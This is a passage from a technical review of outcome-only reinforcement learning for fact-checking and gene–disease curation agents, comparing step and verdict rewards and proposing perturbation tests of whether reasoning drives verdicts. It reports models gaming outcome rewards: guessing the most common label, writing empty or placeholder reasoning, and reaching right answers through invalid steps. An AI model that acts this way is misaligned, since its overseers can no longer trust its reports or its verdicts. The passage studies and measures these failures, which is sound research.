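ClinGen's scoring rules make it even less likely that the verdicts came from the evidence. According to *Systematic gene-disease relationship (GDR) curation unveils 61 gene-disease associations*, a gene-disease pair needs 12 to 18 points to be rated Definitive or Strong, 7 to 11 for Moderate and 1 to 6 for Limited. Genetic evidence can contribute up to 12 points and experimental evidence up to 6, so a pair with only experimental evidence cannot be rated above Limited. A Definitive rating also requires that the finding has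 held up over time, usually in at least two independent studies over three years.

One of Lee and colleagues' showcase examples breaks ClinGen's rules. It paired the gene OCRL with oculocerebrorenal syndrome, and the only article was a zebrafish study. A 4-billion-parameter supervisor trained with both rewards called the model-systems and rescue specialists, and both correctly reported evidence. The supervisor then labeled the relationship "Definitive", citing two robust kinds of evidence. The label matched the experts' and the calls were exactly right, so this rollout would receive the maximum reward. But under ClinGen's rules, these two findings could support no more than "Limited". The supervisor may have used information from its earlier training that OCRL causes the disease, or it may have repeated the most common label. Neither reward checks whether the verdict follows from the calls,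 and in this example it doesn't.

If the verdict hardly depends on the reports, that would explain why verdict-only training let the calls get worse. With the syndromic panel's labels, always answering "Definitive" would earn an average outcome reward of 2.81 out of 4. Once all eight rollouts for a pair give the same answer, they give GRPO no training signal, even if their calls differ. The supervisor also received expert-quality reports throughout training. If it had needed them to reach the right verdict, better calls should have earned more reward, but call F1 fell in all three teams.

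### Step rewards in fact checking

In ProFact, the fact-checking system by Yang and colleagues, a model writes up to five questions about a claim, answers them from a fixed collection of web documents and chooses one of four labels: Supported, Refuted, Not Enough Evidence or Conflicting Evidence. The step rewards use METEOR to measure how closely the model's wording matches the annotators'. METEOR counts shared words and also accepts different forms of a word. Yang and colleagues trained four models with these step rewards and four with the verdict reward alone, and tested them on 500 claims.

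They report accuracy and the AVeriTeC score, which counts a verdict only if the label is right and the evidence is adequate. Evidence is adequate if the model's questions and answers score above 0.25 in similarity to the annotators'. In the Eiffel Tower example, the rollout where the model found only ticket prices and guessed "false" would count towards accuracy but should fail this test. The evidence requirement matters because readers have no reason to believe a fact-check with irrelevant evidence, even if its label is right.

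| Model | Rewards | Similarity of questions and answers | Accuracy | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Verdict only | 27.20 | 64.60% | 34.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Verdict and steps | 31.14 | 68.80% | 47.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verdict only | 25.67 | 62.80% | 31.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verdict and steps | 30.36 | 70.20% | 48.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | Verdict only | 27.88 | 66.00% | 39.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | Verdict and steps | 30.11 | 69.60% | 46.20 |
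| Qwen3-8B | Verdict only | 27.26 | 64.20% | 35.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict and steps | 30.02 | 70.28% | 46.40 |

Only 53% of the smallest model's correct verdicts had adequate evidence after verdict-only training, compared with 69% with step rewards. This increase accounted for most of the model's 13.4-point gain in AVeriTeC score. If the share had stayed at 53%, the model's higher accuracy would have added only about 2 points.

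However, the size of the gain depends partly on where the cut-off is. On the table's scale of 0 to 100, the cut-off is 25 and the models' average similarity is between 25.67 and 31.14, so a modest change in wording can move many claims across the cut-off. The smallest model's similarity rose by only 3.9 points.

Accuracy is better evidence that step rewards helped, because it doesn't depend on how the model worded its questions. It rose by 3.6 to 7.4 points across the four models. If the two versions had been tested on separate sets of 500 claims, the standard error of each difference would be about 3 points. Any one of the smaller gains could therefore be luck, but gains in all four models are less likely to be. Yang and colleagues don't give the distribution of labels either, so it isn't clear how much better any of these systems does than giving the same answer every time.

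The comparison has no untrained version of ProFact, so it is also unclear whether verdict-only training made ProFact's questions worse or just failed to improve them. The closest substitute is InFact, an untrained fact-checking system with a similar sequence of stages. With the three smaller models, InFact's questions were about as similar to the annotators' questions as verdict-only ProFact's were. With the largest model, they were less similar (35.5 for InFact, 40.3 for ProFact). Verdict-only training therefore probably did little harm to the questions.

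The training algorithm mattered as much as the step rewards. When Yang and colleagues trained the smallest model with PPO instead of GRPO and kept the step rewards, it scored 31.0 on AVeriTeC, lower than the 34.4 it scored with GRPO when only the verdict was rewarded.

### One total for the whole rollout

Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to credit assignment. They say step rewards help identify whether a failure came from the model's questions, searches or reasoning. But they apply ordinary GRPO to the sum of the three stages' rewards, so a bad question in a rollout with an above-average total still gets a positive advantage. Lee and colleagues do the same with their combined reward, so in both studies the step rewards only change which rollouts score above average.

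Step rewards also give the model something to learn from when the verdicts agree. Suppose four rollouts all reach the right label, and their question and search rewards total 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82. Verdict-only training would give all four an advantage of zero. With step rewards, the standard deviation is only 0.045, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A difference of 0.12 in word overlap now affects the model as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong verdict in an evenly split group. On easy claims, where every rollout gets the verdict right, the model therefore learns only to match the annotators.

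This may well be useful, since the annotators' questions contain information that the label doesn't. A model that has seen what professional questions look like can search better. But this means both studies compare training with and without a good deal of extra expert information, so they provide little evidence on whether sparse rewards are the main problem.

### Training and testing on the same annotations

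In both studies, the step rewards are nearly identical to the step measures. ProFact earns reward for METEOR similarity to the annotators' questions and answers, and the AVeriTeC score applies a cut-off to that similarity. Lee and colleagues rewarded their single agents for evidence F1, which is the step measure itself. The test of their supervisors was slightly more independent, because the supervisors were rewarded only for their calls and untrained specialists then had to find the evidence. Still, a team can find the annotated evidence only if the supervisor sends the right specialist to the right article.

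Higher step scores after such training show that the model learned to match annotations on new cases. This is an achievement, especially for Lee and colleagues, who tested on panels the model had never seen. But the higher scores don't show that an independent expert would find the steps more sensible.

Word overlap is a particularly weak guide to a question's meaning. "Which building overtook the Eiffel Tower?" and "Which building did the Eiffel Tower overtake?" share nearly all their words, but the answer to the first is the Chrysler Building and the answer to the second is the Washington Monument. "What was the world's tallest structure in early 1931?" shares few words with either, but its answer would settle the claim. ProFact's reward also doesn't penalize extra questions, which may match one of the annotators' questions by chance. Yang and colleagues had to limit every system to five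 questions to keep the comparison fair.

### Valid steps that the experts didn't record

The annotations are incomplete. ClinGen tells its curators to give an overview of the most pertinent evidence, not a systematic review, and a panel has little reason to record more once it has enough evidence for its classification. If an agent correctly judges an unrecorded experiment to be relevant, Lee and colleagues' reward would count that judgment as a mistake.

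Calling a specialist whose evidence the experts did not record can greatly reduce the reward. Suppose an article contains good evidence from both a zebrafish model and gene expression, but the experts recorded only the zebrafish evidence. A supervisor that calls both specialists and reaches the right verdict gets a combined reward of about 1.2. A supervisor that calls only the model-systems specialist and gets the verdict wrong by one level receives 3. Training would favour the second supervisor, although the first was more thorough and correct.

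Experts also use discretion when they weigh evidence. *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms* (Wright, Thaxton and colleagues, 2024) describes how curators start from a default score for each piece of evidence. They can change the score within set limits if they give a reason, and they can also set it to zero. The annotations therefore record one panel's reasonable judgement, and another panel might have judged differently.

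Comparing a model's labels with the experts' does not check its explanations, even if every label matches. *CGBench* (2025) tested eight language models on ClinGen's evidence and used another model to compare their explanations with the experts'. The explanations sometimes did not match. Reasoning models were better than others at extracting relevant evidence but comparatively poor at telling weak evidence from strong, which a verdict such as "Moderate" requires.

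As an alternative to comparing a model's questions with an annotator's, *DeLIVeR* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to plan questions for fact checking using rewards for format, structure and accuracy. This gives the model some freedom to find its own route. However, its questions are used to search a network of facts that the researchers built only from the evidence supplied with each dataset, so the original choice of evidence still limits what the model can find.

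A stronger test would have experts grade both systems' steps without knowing which reward had produced them, and accept any sound route to the verdict. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report such a test. Until someone runs one, a low step score could mean careless steps or a different but valid approach. The low scores after verdict-only training probably reflect some of both.

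### A verifier trained on verdicts alone

Outcome-only training can also produce a very good checker. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied lazy agents) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct. The model acts as both a forward agent, which follows the solution from the problem to the answer, and a backward agent, which starts from the answer and checks that it meets the problem's conditions. Each agent plans its checks, carries them out with up to three calls to a Python program, and answers "true" or "false".

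The researchers had a language model write examples of such checks and kept those that ended in the right verdict. They trained their verifier to imitate 15,000 of these, then trained it with GRPO on another 50,000 samples. The reward was 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with no reward for individual steps.

To test the verifier, Zhang and colleagues had another model write 128 solutions to each problem and let different checkers pick one. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct:

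| Checker | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without the new training | 72.4% | 92.2% | 51.9% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores each step | 70.2% | 95.4% | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| AgentV-RL, 4 billion parameters | 79.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% | 53.3% |

The verifier trained on verdicts beat the best process reward model on three of the four tests and lost on GSM8K, the easiest. A strong verifier evidently doesn't need step supervision. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because Qwen3-4B was already ahead of the process reward model on MATH500 before the new training. AgentV-RL also generates about 8,300 tokens per solution, so choosing among 128 solutions takes roughly a million tokens.

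It is also hard to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. Zhang and colleagues report that it improved on imitation alone. But they describe their comparison of model sizes as covering untrained versions, and the 4-billion-parameter model's scores there are exactly the same as the fully trained model's. At least one of these descriptions must be wrong.

Mathematics is a favourable case for a verdict reward, as Uesato and colleagues cautioned, and here a Python program could also check the calculations. It probably also helped that Zhang and colleagues left out problems for which the sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. The verifier therefore couldn't rely on recognising an easy or a hard problem, and had to look at the solution. The gene–disease supervisor could have relied on a similar shortcut if most of its pairs were Definitive.

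The verifier also did well outside mathematics. With a web search tool, it correctly judged 66% of sampled answers to HotpotQA questions, compared with 40% for Qwen3-4B. The test used only 150 questions, and an untrained model with 24 billion parameters reached 63%.

Nobody compared the verifier's steps with expert annotations, so it may sometimes have rejected a wrong solution for the wrong reason and still earned the full reward. Indirect evidence suggests that its criticisms were sound. When the model that wrote the solutions revised them using the verifier's feedback, its accuracy on Gaokao 2023 rose from about 37% to 75.6% in one round, compared with 64.9% when the feedback came from Qwen3-4B. A gain this large suggests that the feedback was useful, but doesn't show that the verifier found the original mistakes. A "false" verdict alone could prompt the model to try again, and a verifier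 that solved the problem itself could simply pass on the answer.

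## Testing whether the written reasoning affects the verdict

Expert annotations are expensive, and matching them doesn't show that an agent used the steps it wrote. A developer can test this by changing or removing the steps and checking whether the answer changes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* describes two automatic measures for a single model's reasoning. Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on the reasoning, and sufficiency measures whether another model can get an answer from the reasoning alone.

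### Causal importance

To measure causal importance, a program cuts the reasoning off after each token in turn and makes the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens, and $p_T$ its probability after all T tokens. Then

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

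JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when $p_k$ and $p_T$ are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose the reasoning has four tokens, and the probability of the answer after each is 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.53, so the score is (0.53 + 0.53 + 0 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.27. If the probability were 0.9 throughout, the score would be 0, because the model would in effect have chosen its answer before writing anything.

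The score also depends on where the decisive step comes in the reasoning. If it comes a tenth of the way through and the rest is checking, the score is 0.05. If the same step comes nine tenths of the way through, the score is 0.48, although the answer depends on it just as much.

### Sufficiency

To measure sufficiency, a program first deletes the answer y from the reasoning t wherever it appears word for word, leaving t′. A second model, the verifier, then follows the remaining reasoning twice, once with the question q and once without it:

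$$\mathrm{SR}=\mathbf{1}\big[\,v(q,t')=v(t')\,\big]$$

Here v is the verifier's answer, and the score is 1 if its two answers match and 0 if they differ. If the reasoning contains everything needed, seeing the question shouldn't change the verifier's answer.

One of the test problems was to solve 91a + 101 = 2103, which gives a = 22. The two pieces of reasoning below are simplified, and the probabilities are invented:

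| Reasoning | Probability of "22" before and after reasoning | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2103 − 101 = 2002. Divide this by 91." | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| "Subtract the constant, then divide by the coefficient." | 0.1 and 0.9 | Above 0 | 0 |

Anyone can follow the calculation in the first row, but the model could already get the answer without it. The advice in the second row helped the model, though it is useless to a reader who can't see the equation.

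The formula compares the verifier's two answers only with each other, so reasoning could pass even if it led the verifier to a different answer from the model's. The verifier may also reply that it found no answer. The printed formula would count two such replies as agreement, so implementations should count them as failures.

### Forty puzzles

The researchers applied both measures to Qwen2.5-3B before and after outcome-only training with GRPO. They used 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles such as small sudokus and matrix rotations. They chose tasks that the untrained model sometimes got right, and preferred those with many possible answers over yes/no questions. For each task, they trained on 20,000 examples with eight rollouts each. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier.

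Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Tasks that started with higher scores tended to end with higher ones (the rank correlation was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency). Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy improved by less.

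These counts support the paper's title, but they don't show that outcome-only training usually damages reasoning, because each measure fell on slightly less than half of the tasks. The counts also treat a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 the same as a fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

Some of the trained models' reasoning was empty. On matrix puzzles, the 3-billion-parameter model learned to list the required operations without writing down any intermediate matrix. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up writing only the placeholder text from its instructions, "reasoning process here".

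The researchers then trained separate models to answer directly, with no reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning models were on average 5.3 points less accurate than the direct ones, while on the other tasks they were 18 points more accurate. This is the strongest evidence in the audit because it doesn't depend on how a model reacts to a cut. It also suggests that the two measures can identify tasks where a model's reasoning isn't helping.

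Reasoning might still help with a task that has a low score. On eight low-scoring tasks, final accuracy was higher when the model had first learned to imitate expert reasoning. Outcome-only training alone may not have taught the model a useful way to reason.

### Other models and harder mathematics

The researchers repeated the audit with three other models. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B, causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks, but sufficiency generally rose. Llama-3.2-3B also had low scores, especially where its reasoning had shrunk to almost nothing. The results for the two other Qwen models suggest that larger models write clearer reasoning, but 7 billion parameters is still small, and the audit can't show whether the trend continues beyond that size.

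The results were much better on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The researchers suggest that training improves reasoning when a model can't learn the task without reasoning.

But the improved reasoning in their example is wrong. The problem asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. This is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), two of which lie outside the region, and calculates its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. A verifier following these steps would get 4.5 with or without the question, and the model may well have needed them to reach its answer, so false reasoning can do well on both measures.

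### What a cut changes besides the reasoning

A model trained to finish its reasoning before answering rarely has to answer partway through. If truncating the reasoning changes the answer, the cause may be the missing content or the unfamiliar situation of being made to answer early.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) separated the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of disrupting its format. In its task, Qwen3-8B had to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Cutting the reasoning halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without any reasoning, the model almost always chose to speak, so disrupting the format was enough to change many decisions. The paper uses the 12.6-point difference between cutting and filler as its estimate of how much the content of the first half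 mattered.

They also trained the model with GRPO, rewarding only correct decisions, using three random seeds. Half of the real reasoning preserved more decisions than filler did in two runs, by 4.6 and 11.0 points, but fewer in the third, by 7.0 points. A single training run therefore can't establish whether outcome-only training makes a model rely more or less on its reasoning, and some of the rises and falls across the 40 puzzles could be chance.

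Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, shuffle the lines of the reasoning instead of removing any, and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. This works for a calculation in which each line builds on the last. But a fact-checker's reasoning may be a list of independent facts, and shuffling them would have little effect even if every fact were essential. Yu and colleagues also calculate the probabilities with a frozen copy of the model from before training. An auditor would need to use the trained model to find out whether it relies on its own reasoning.

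True/false verdicts cause further problems for both measures. A model that starts undecided gives each verdict a probability of 0.5, and the divergence between that and certainty is only 0.31. Even if the verdict depends entirely on the reasoning, causal importance will fall below the 0.15 cut-off when the decisive step comes in roughly the first half of the reasoning. Mendi and Bent found that measures based on the answer's probability were uninformative in their two-choice task, because the model was almost certain of its decision whether its reasoning was present, absent or corrupted.

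Sufficiency is poorly suited to fact checking because a verifier given only the reasoning may be unable to identify the claim it should judge. For a question such as "Which building overtook the Eiffel Tower?", deleting the answer also deletes the main finding. The measure is also permissive, since a strong verifier can fill in missing steps itself. GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same scores as GPT-4o-mini, with a correlation of 0.97, but two models from the same company may well fill in the same missing steps.

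### A procedure for a claim-checking team

In a team of agents, a developer can change the evidence, queries and messages as well as the thoughts. The procedure proposed here combines tests from several studies. None of those studies ran all the tests on a team trained only on verdicts.

The developer takes a finished rollout, changes one step, keeps everything before it, and reruns everything after it. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes this kind of test for a single agent. In slightly simplified notation, the new answer is

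$$a^*=f\big(q,\;s_1,\dots,s_{k-1},\,s'_k,\,s^*_{k+1},\dots,s^*_n\big)$$

where q is the claim, s′ is the changed step and the starred steps are the new ones that follow. Blocking attention to a message, as Zhang and colleagues did, measured its effect on the next message, whereas this test measures the effect on the verdict.

| Change | Example for the Eiffel Tower claim | Expected result if the verdict depends on it |
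|---|---|---|
| Withhold the evidence | Replace the retrieved pages with pages about another claim | "Not enough evidence" if allowed, otherwise a guess |
| Contradict the evidence | Change the Chrysler Building's completion date to 1935 on every page | "True" |
| Swap a query | Search for ticket prices instead of rival buildings | A less reliable verdict, unless a later query finds the missing fact |
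| Blank a message | Replace the search agent's report with neutral text of the same length | A less reliable verdict, unless another message contains the same fact |

**Withholding the evidence.** *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports almost exactly this test. The researchers gave fact-checking systems evidence written for other claims and counted how often they still reached a definite verdict. Out of 300 claims, a single 9-billion-parameter model did so on 43, a 27-billion-parameter model on 21, and two versions of a team with several roles on 38 and 25. Between 63% and 81% of these verdicts matched the correct label, so the systems may have remembered the facts or guessed from the wording of the claim. The test worked because the systems could decline to decide. If they had been forced to choose "true" or "false", they would have guessed on many of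 the remaining claims, and those guesses would have looked like real verdicts.

Irrelevant pages can also mislead an agent. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), search agents answered fewer questions correctly when the useful documents were missing from the search index than when they couldn't search at all. A changed verdict therefore doesn't prove that the original verdict depended on the original evidence. Running the team with no pages would help separate the effect of losing useful evidence from the effect of being misled by irrelevant pages.

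**Contradicting the evidence.** This test is more informative than withholding evidence because it predicts a particular verdict. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used both tests on agents deciding whether to take actions such as issuing a refund. Withholding a decisive record reduced the rate at which three agents acted by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of cases. Changing the record to rule out the action reduced the rate by 55 to 70 points, although on a smaller set of cases.

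The altered evidence needs checking too. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026), human annotators examined 100 pieces of evidence that a language model had helped to rewrite and found that 12% didn't support the intended label. If a verdict stays the same after a faulty edit, the agent may have read the evidence correctly.

**Swapping a query.** A query can affect the verdict through later searches, so the developer must rerun those too. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) reran later searches after deleting single documents from the search results of an agent that used Qwen2.5-7B without further training. In one rollout, a passage naming Linda Lingle as Hawaii's sixth governor didn't mention her political party, but the agent needed her name to search for it.

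Across 23,322 cases, deleting a document had a median effect of zero on the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless classed 37% of the documents as helpful on balance. That share may be too high. They report no reruns with nothing deleted, so some of the apparent help could be ordinary variation between runs, and deleting a document slightly improved the answer on average.

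In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's evidence fixed while they hid, showed or reversed another agent's message. They tested five receiving models on five sets of tasks. The receivers could solve 2,667 items from the evidence alone, but they got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong when they saw the message. In 77 of the 82 cases that the researchers examined, the receiver had adopted the sender's particular wrong answer, often while citing the right evidence.

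When the receivers had their own evidence, messages lowered average accuracy by only 0.6 points because the helpful and harmful ones nearly cancelled out. A developer who compared accuracy with and without messages would conclude that they hardly mattered, so the test should count changed verdicts in both directions.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) has a good design for separating the effect of a message's content from the message's other effects. The researchers froze all earlier work, then gave the receiving agent the original message, no message, or neutral text with the same word count. In other conditions, they changed the sender's label or delivered the message only after the agent had committed to an action.

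### Controls and counting

Some verdicts will change even if the edit is irrelevant. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), adding a neutral sentence to an agent's reasoning changed its preferred action in 9.6% of tests. Every edit should therefore be compared with a harmless one, such as rewording a sentence or replacing one irrelevant page with another. The developer should also rerun some rollouts with no edit.

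Suppose a developer tests 200 claims with true/false verdicts and gets these results. The numbers are invented to show the calculation:

| Change | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| None, rerun only | 12 (6%) |
| Neutral sentence added to the search agent's report | 18 (9%) |
| One query swapped | 30 (15%) |
| Search agent's report blanked | 58 (29%) |
| Evidence contradicted | 130 (65%) |

Swapping a query changed the verdict 6 percentage points more often than the neutral sentence did. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 3.2 points, so the effect is uncertain. Blanking the report changed the verdict 20 points more often than the neutral sentence did, with a standard error of about 3.8 points under the same assumption, so the report clearly affects the verdict.

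The 29% understates how many verdicts depended on the report, because a verdict agent that has to guess will repeat its original verdict half the time. If dependent verdicts change 50% of the time and the rest change 9% of the time, the dependent share is (0.29 − 0.09)/(0.50 − 0.09) ≈ 49%. When the evidence is contradicted, dependent verdicts should always change, so the estimate is (0.65 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09) ≈ 62%. This estimate may be higher than the first because false evidence can persuade a verdict agent that would otherwise have answered from memory.

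If the team can also answer "not enough evidence", the developer should count changes to that label separately from changes between "true" and "false". *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) makes this distinction when it swaps labels that mark sources as trustworthy or untrustworthy. Removing the only good evidence should make a careful team answer "not enough evidence", while a change from "false" to "true" would suggest the team was guessing or the replacement pages had misled it.

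Rerunning the whole team can hide a step's effect, because the agents may correct the problem. After a blank report, the question agent might ask again and find the Chrysler Building on the second attempt. Models can also compensate within a single response. *OS-Pruner* (2026) found that some models whose reasoning was cut very early continued reasoning in the answer section. The developer can rerun the verdict agent alone to measure the report's direct effect, then rerun the whole team to see whether the team can recover.

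Repeated information can hide a report's effect as well, as it does with SHARP's credit scores, so the developer should also blank together all the reports that contain the same fact. If the verdict is still "false" with every report blanked, the verdict agent is probably relying on memory, the wording of the claim or a tendency to answer "false".

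## Finding failures that a good verdict score hides

Rerunning a team without its evidence can show that its verdict came from another source, but identifying that source takes further tests. Even a team that uses its evidence can write faulty reasoning, contradict that reasoning in its verdict, or drift into language that people can't follow. Rollouts with any of these problems still earn the full outcome reward when the verdict is right, so accuracy alone won't reveal them.

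Most of the evidence comes from open models working on mathematics, video questions or factual questions. Companies usually train frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, on a mixture of rewards, so those models' faults can't simply be blamed on outcome-only training.

### Guessing the common label

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, divide a model's right answers into those it reasons out and those it guesses. Suppose the model reasons its way to the right answer with probability p, and otherwise picks one of k possible answers at random. The share of its right answers that come from reasoning is then

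$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/k}$$

With p = 0.2, this share is one half when there are four options and one third when the verdict is true or false.

Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding lucky guesses teaches the model to guess, but training also penalises unlucky guesses. In the true/false case, 60% of all verdicts are right, but only 50% of guesses are. A guess therefore has an average advantage of −0.20, so training still favours reasoning, though the lucky guesses add a lot of noise.

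Guessing becomes a bigger problem when one label is more common than the other. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) works out how GRPO changes a two-way verdict when the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation. Every rollout for a claim moves the same quantity, the log-odds of one label against the other, and what the model learns on one claim can carry over to others. Now suppose a team can't tell true claims from false ones and answers "false" with probability h every time. Each false claim in the training set pushes the team towards "false", and each true claim pushes it away by the same amount. If a share s of the claims are false, the average push is proportional to

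$$(2s-1)\,h(1-h)$$

With s = 0.7, the push is positive for any h between 0 and 1, so the team answers "false" more and more often. Once nearly all its answers are "false", most groups are unanimous and the reward provides little further training signal. The pushes cancel out if there are equal numbers of true and false claims.

Calculating accuracy separately for each label exposes this habit. Suppose 140 of 200 test claims are false, and the team gets 130 of those right but only 18 of the 60 true ones. Its overall accuracy is 74%, just four points higher than always answering "false" would score, and its accuracy on true claims is only 30%.

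A test set with equal numbers of each label is a weaker check. *SEVA* (2026) describes a system that judges whether a source supports a statement. The system learned to answer "not attributable" too often, so it scored better on balanced test sets but worse on one where most statements were supported. The cause was a process reward that gave negative verdicts more ways to earn credit, which shows that rewarding steps can also create a label bias.

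### Remembering the answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, tested whether a model could answer mathematics problems without reasoning. They had used PPO to train the 4-billion-parameter model on final answers alone. They made it reply with only an answer and collected its 64 most likely replies.

Across four test sets, the right answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of the problems. Each problem in AIME 2024, one of the four sets, has 1,000 possible answers, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised many answers before reinforcement learning, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Rough estimation could also explain some of the hits. For one problem whose answer is 809, the model's candidates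 also included 807, 808 and 810.

A developer can adapt this test to fact checking. Both "true" and "false" would appear in any list of likely replies, so only the team's first choice is informative. If the team in the example above also reached 73% without searching, its searches would add one percentage point. Claims about events after the model's training data ends are a cleaner test of what searching adds, because the model can't remember the answers.

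### Missing evidence and repeated claims

An agent that guesses whenever it lacks evidence can't warn its user that the evidence is missing. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested for such guessing by deleting the passages that answered each question from a Wikipedia corpus. Before training with the Search-R1 recipe, a 7-billion-parameter model declined to answer 47% of these questions. After training, it declined only 3% to 14%, depending on the random seed. Exact match gives no reward for a refusal, so even a very unlikely guess is worth making.

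However, every model in the experiment, including the untrained one, declined to answer only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. Training seems mainly to have removed a general reluctance to answer. A developer should therefore run the test both with and without the evidence, because a team that often answers "not enough evidence" may do so regardless of what it finds.

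A penalty for wrong answers can make refusing better than guessing. If a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −λ, then guessing has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). So λ must be above 1 to discourage a coin flip between "true" and "false", and above about 2.3 to discourage always answering "false" when 70% of claims are false.

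GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undo this tuning. In a group with two refusals and six wrong answers, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58, whatever the value of λ. A penalty of λ = 0.1 should rarely discourage an agent from answering, but agents trained this way declined 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 updates.

The EchoSpec experiments also tested what happens when a false claim appears on many pages. The researchers left the original evidence in place and added eight paraphrases of a false answer. This overturned 58% to 73% of previously correct answers across five untrained models and seven published agents trained with reinforcement learning. The paraphrases filled the top search results, and the agents often stopped searching as soon as a passage stated an answer.

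Outcome-only training had a mixed effect. On questions it could answer from the clean corpus, the trained agent still found the original passage 31.2% of the time after the researchers added eight copies, compared with 20.1% for the untrained model. But when it missed the passage, it adopted the false answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the untrained model. A verdict score from a clean corpus wouldn't show this weakness.

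Source labels can also mislead a fact-checker. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* reports a test that swapped "high trust" and "low trust" labels without changing the evidence. The swap altered 10.5% of an 8-billion-parameter model's confident verdicts before GRPO and 15.0% after it, while accuracy went from 67.0% to 65.1%. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no clear change. The training wasn't outcome-only, because the reward also covered citing evidence.

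The larger model doesn't seem to have learned to call a claim false just because its source was low-trust, even though every such claim in the training data was false. Switches between "supported" and "refuted" fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, and the whole increase in verdict switches came from switches to or from "not enough evidence".

*Veri-R1* (2025) gives full reward for a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if the model finds all the reference evidence, which guards against rewarding lucky guesses. Swapping the trust labels still changed 20.3% of the model's confident verdicts, so other information on the page can evidently affect a verdict even when the model finds the right evidence.

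### Right answers from faulty reasoning

*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a flawed positive as a rollout with a right answer but at least one logically invalid step. Flawed positives made up 20% to 40% of the right answers from three models tested on mathematics problems. When the researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but flawed positives stayed at around 30% of its right answers.

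A model's mathematical reasoning can improve even if the share of its right answers that rest on flawed reasoning stays constant. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% while that share stays at 30%, sound solutions rise from 14% to 42% of all attempts, and right answers with flawed reasoning rise from 6% to 18%.

Flaws differ greatly in how much they matter. Mang and colleagues had four annotators examine flawed positives from their outcome-trained model and sort the faults into six types:

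| Type of fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | "Cancelling" the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Checking a rule for 1, 2 and 3, then declaring it true for all numbers | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the right answer after confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |
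| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

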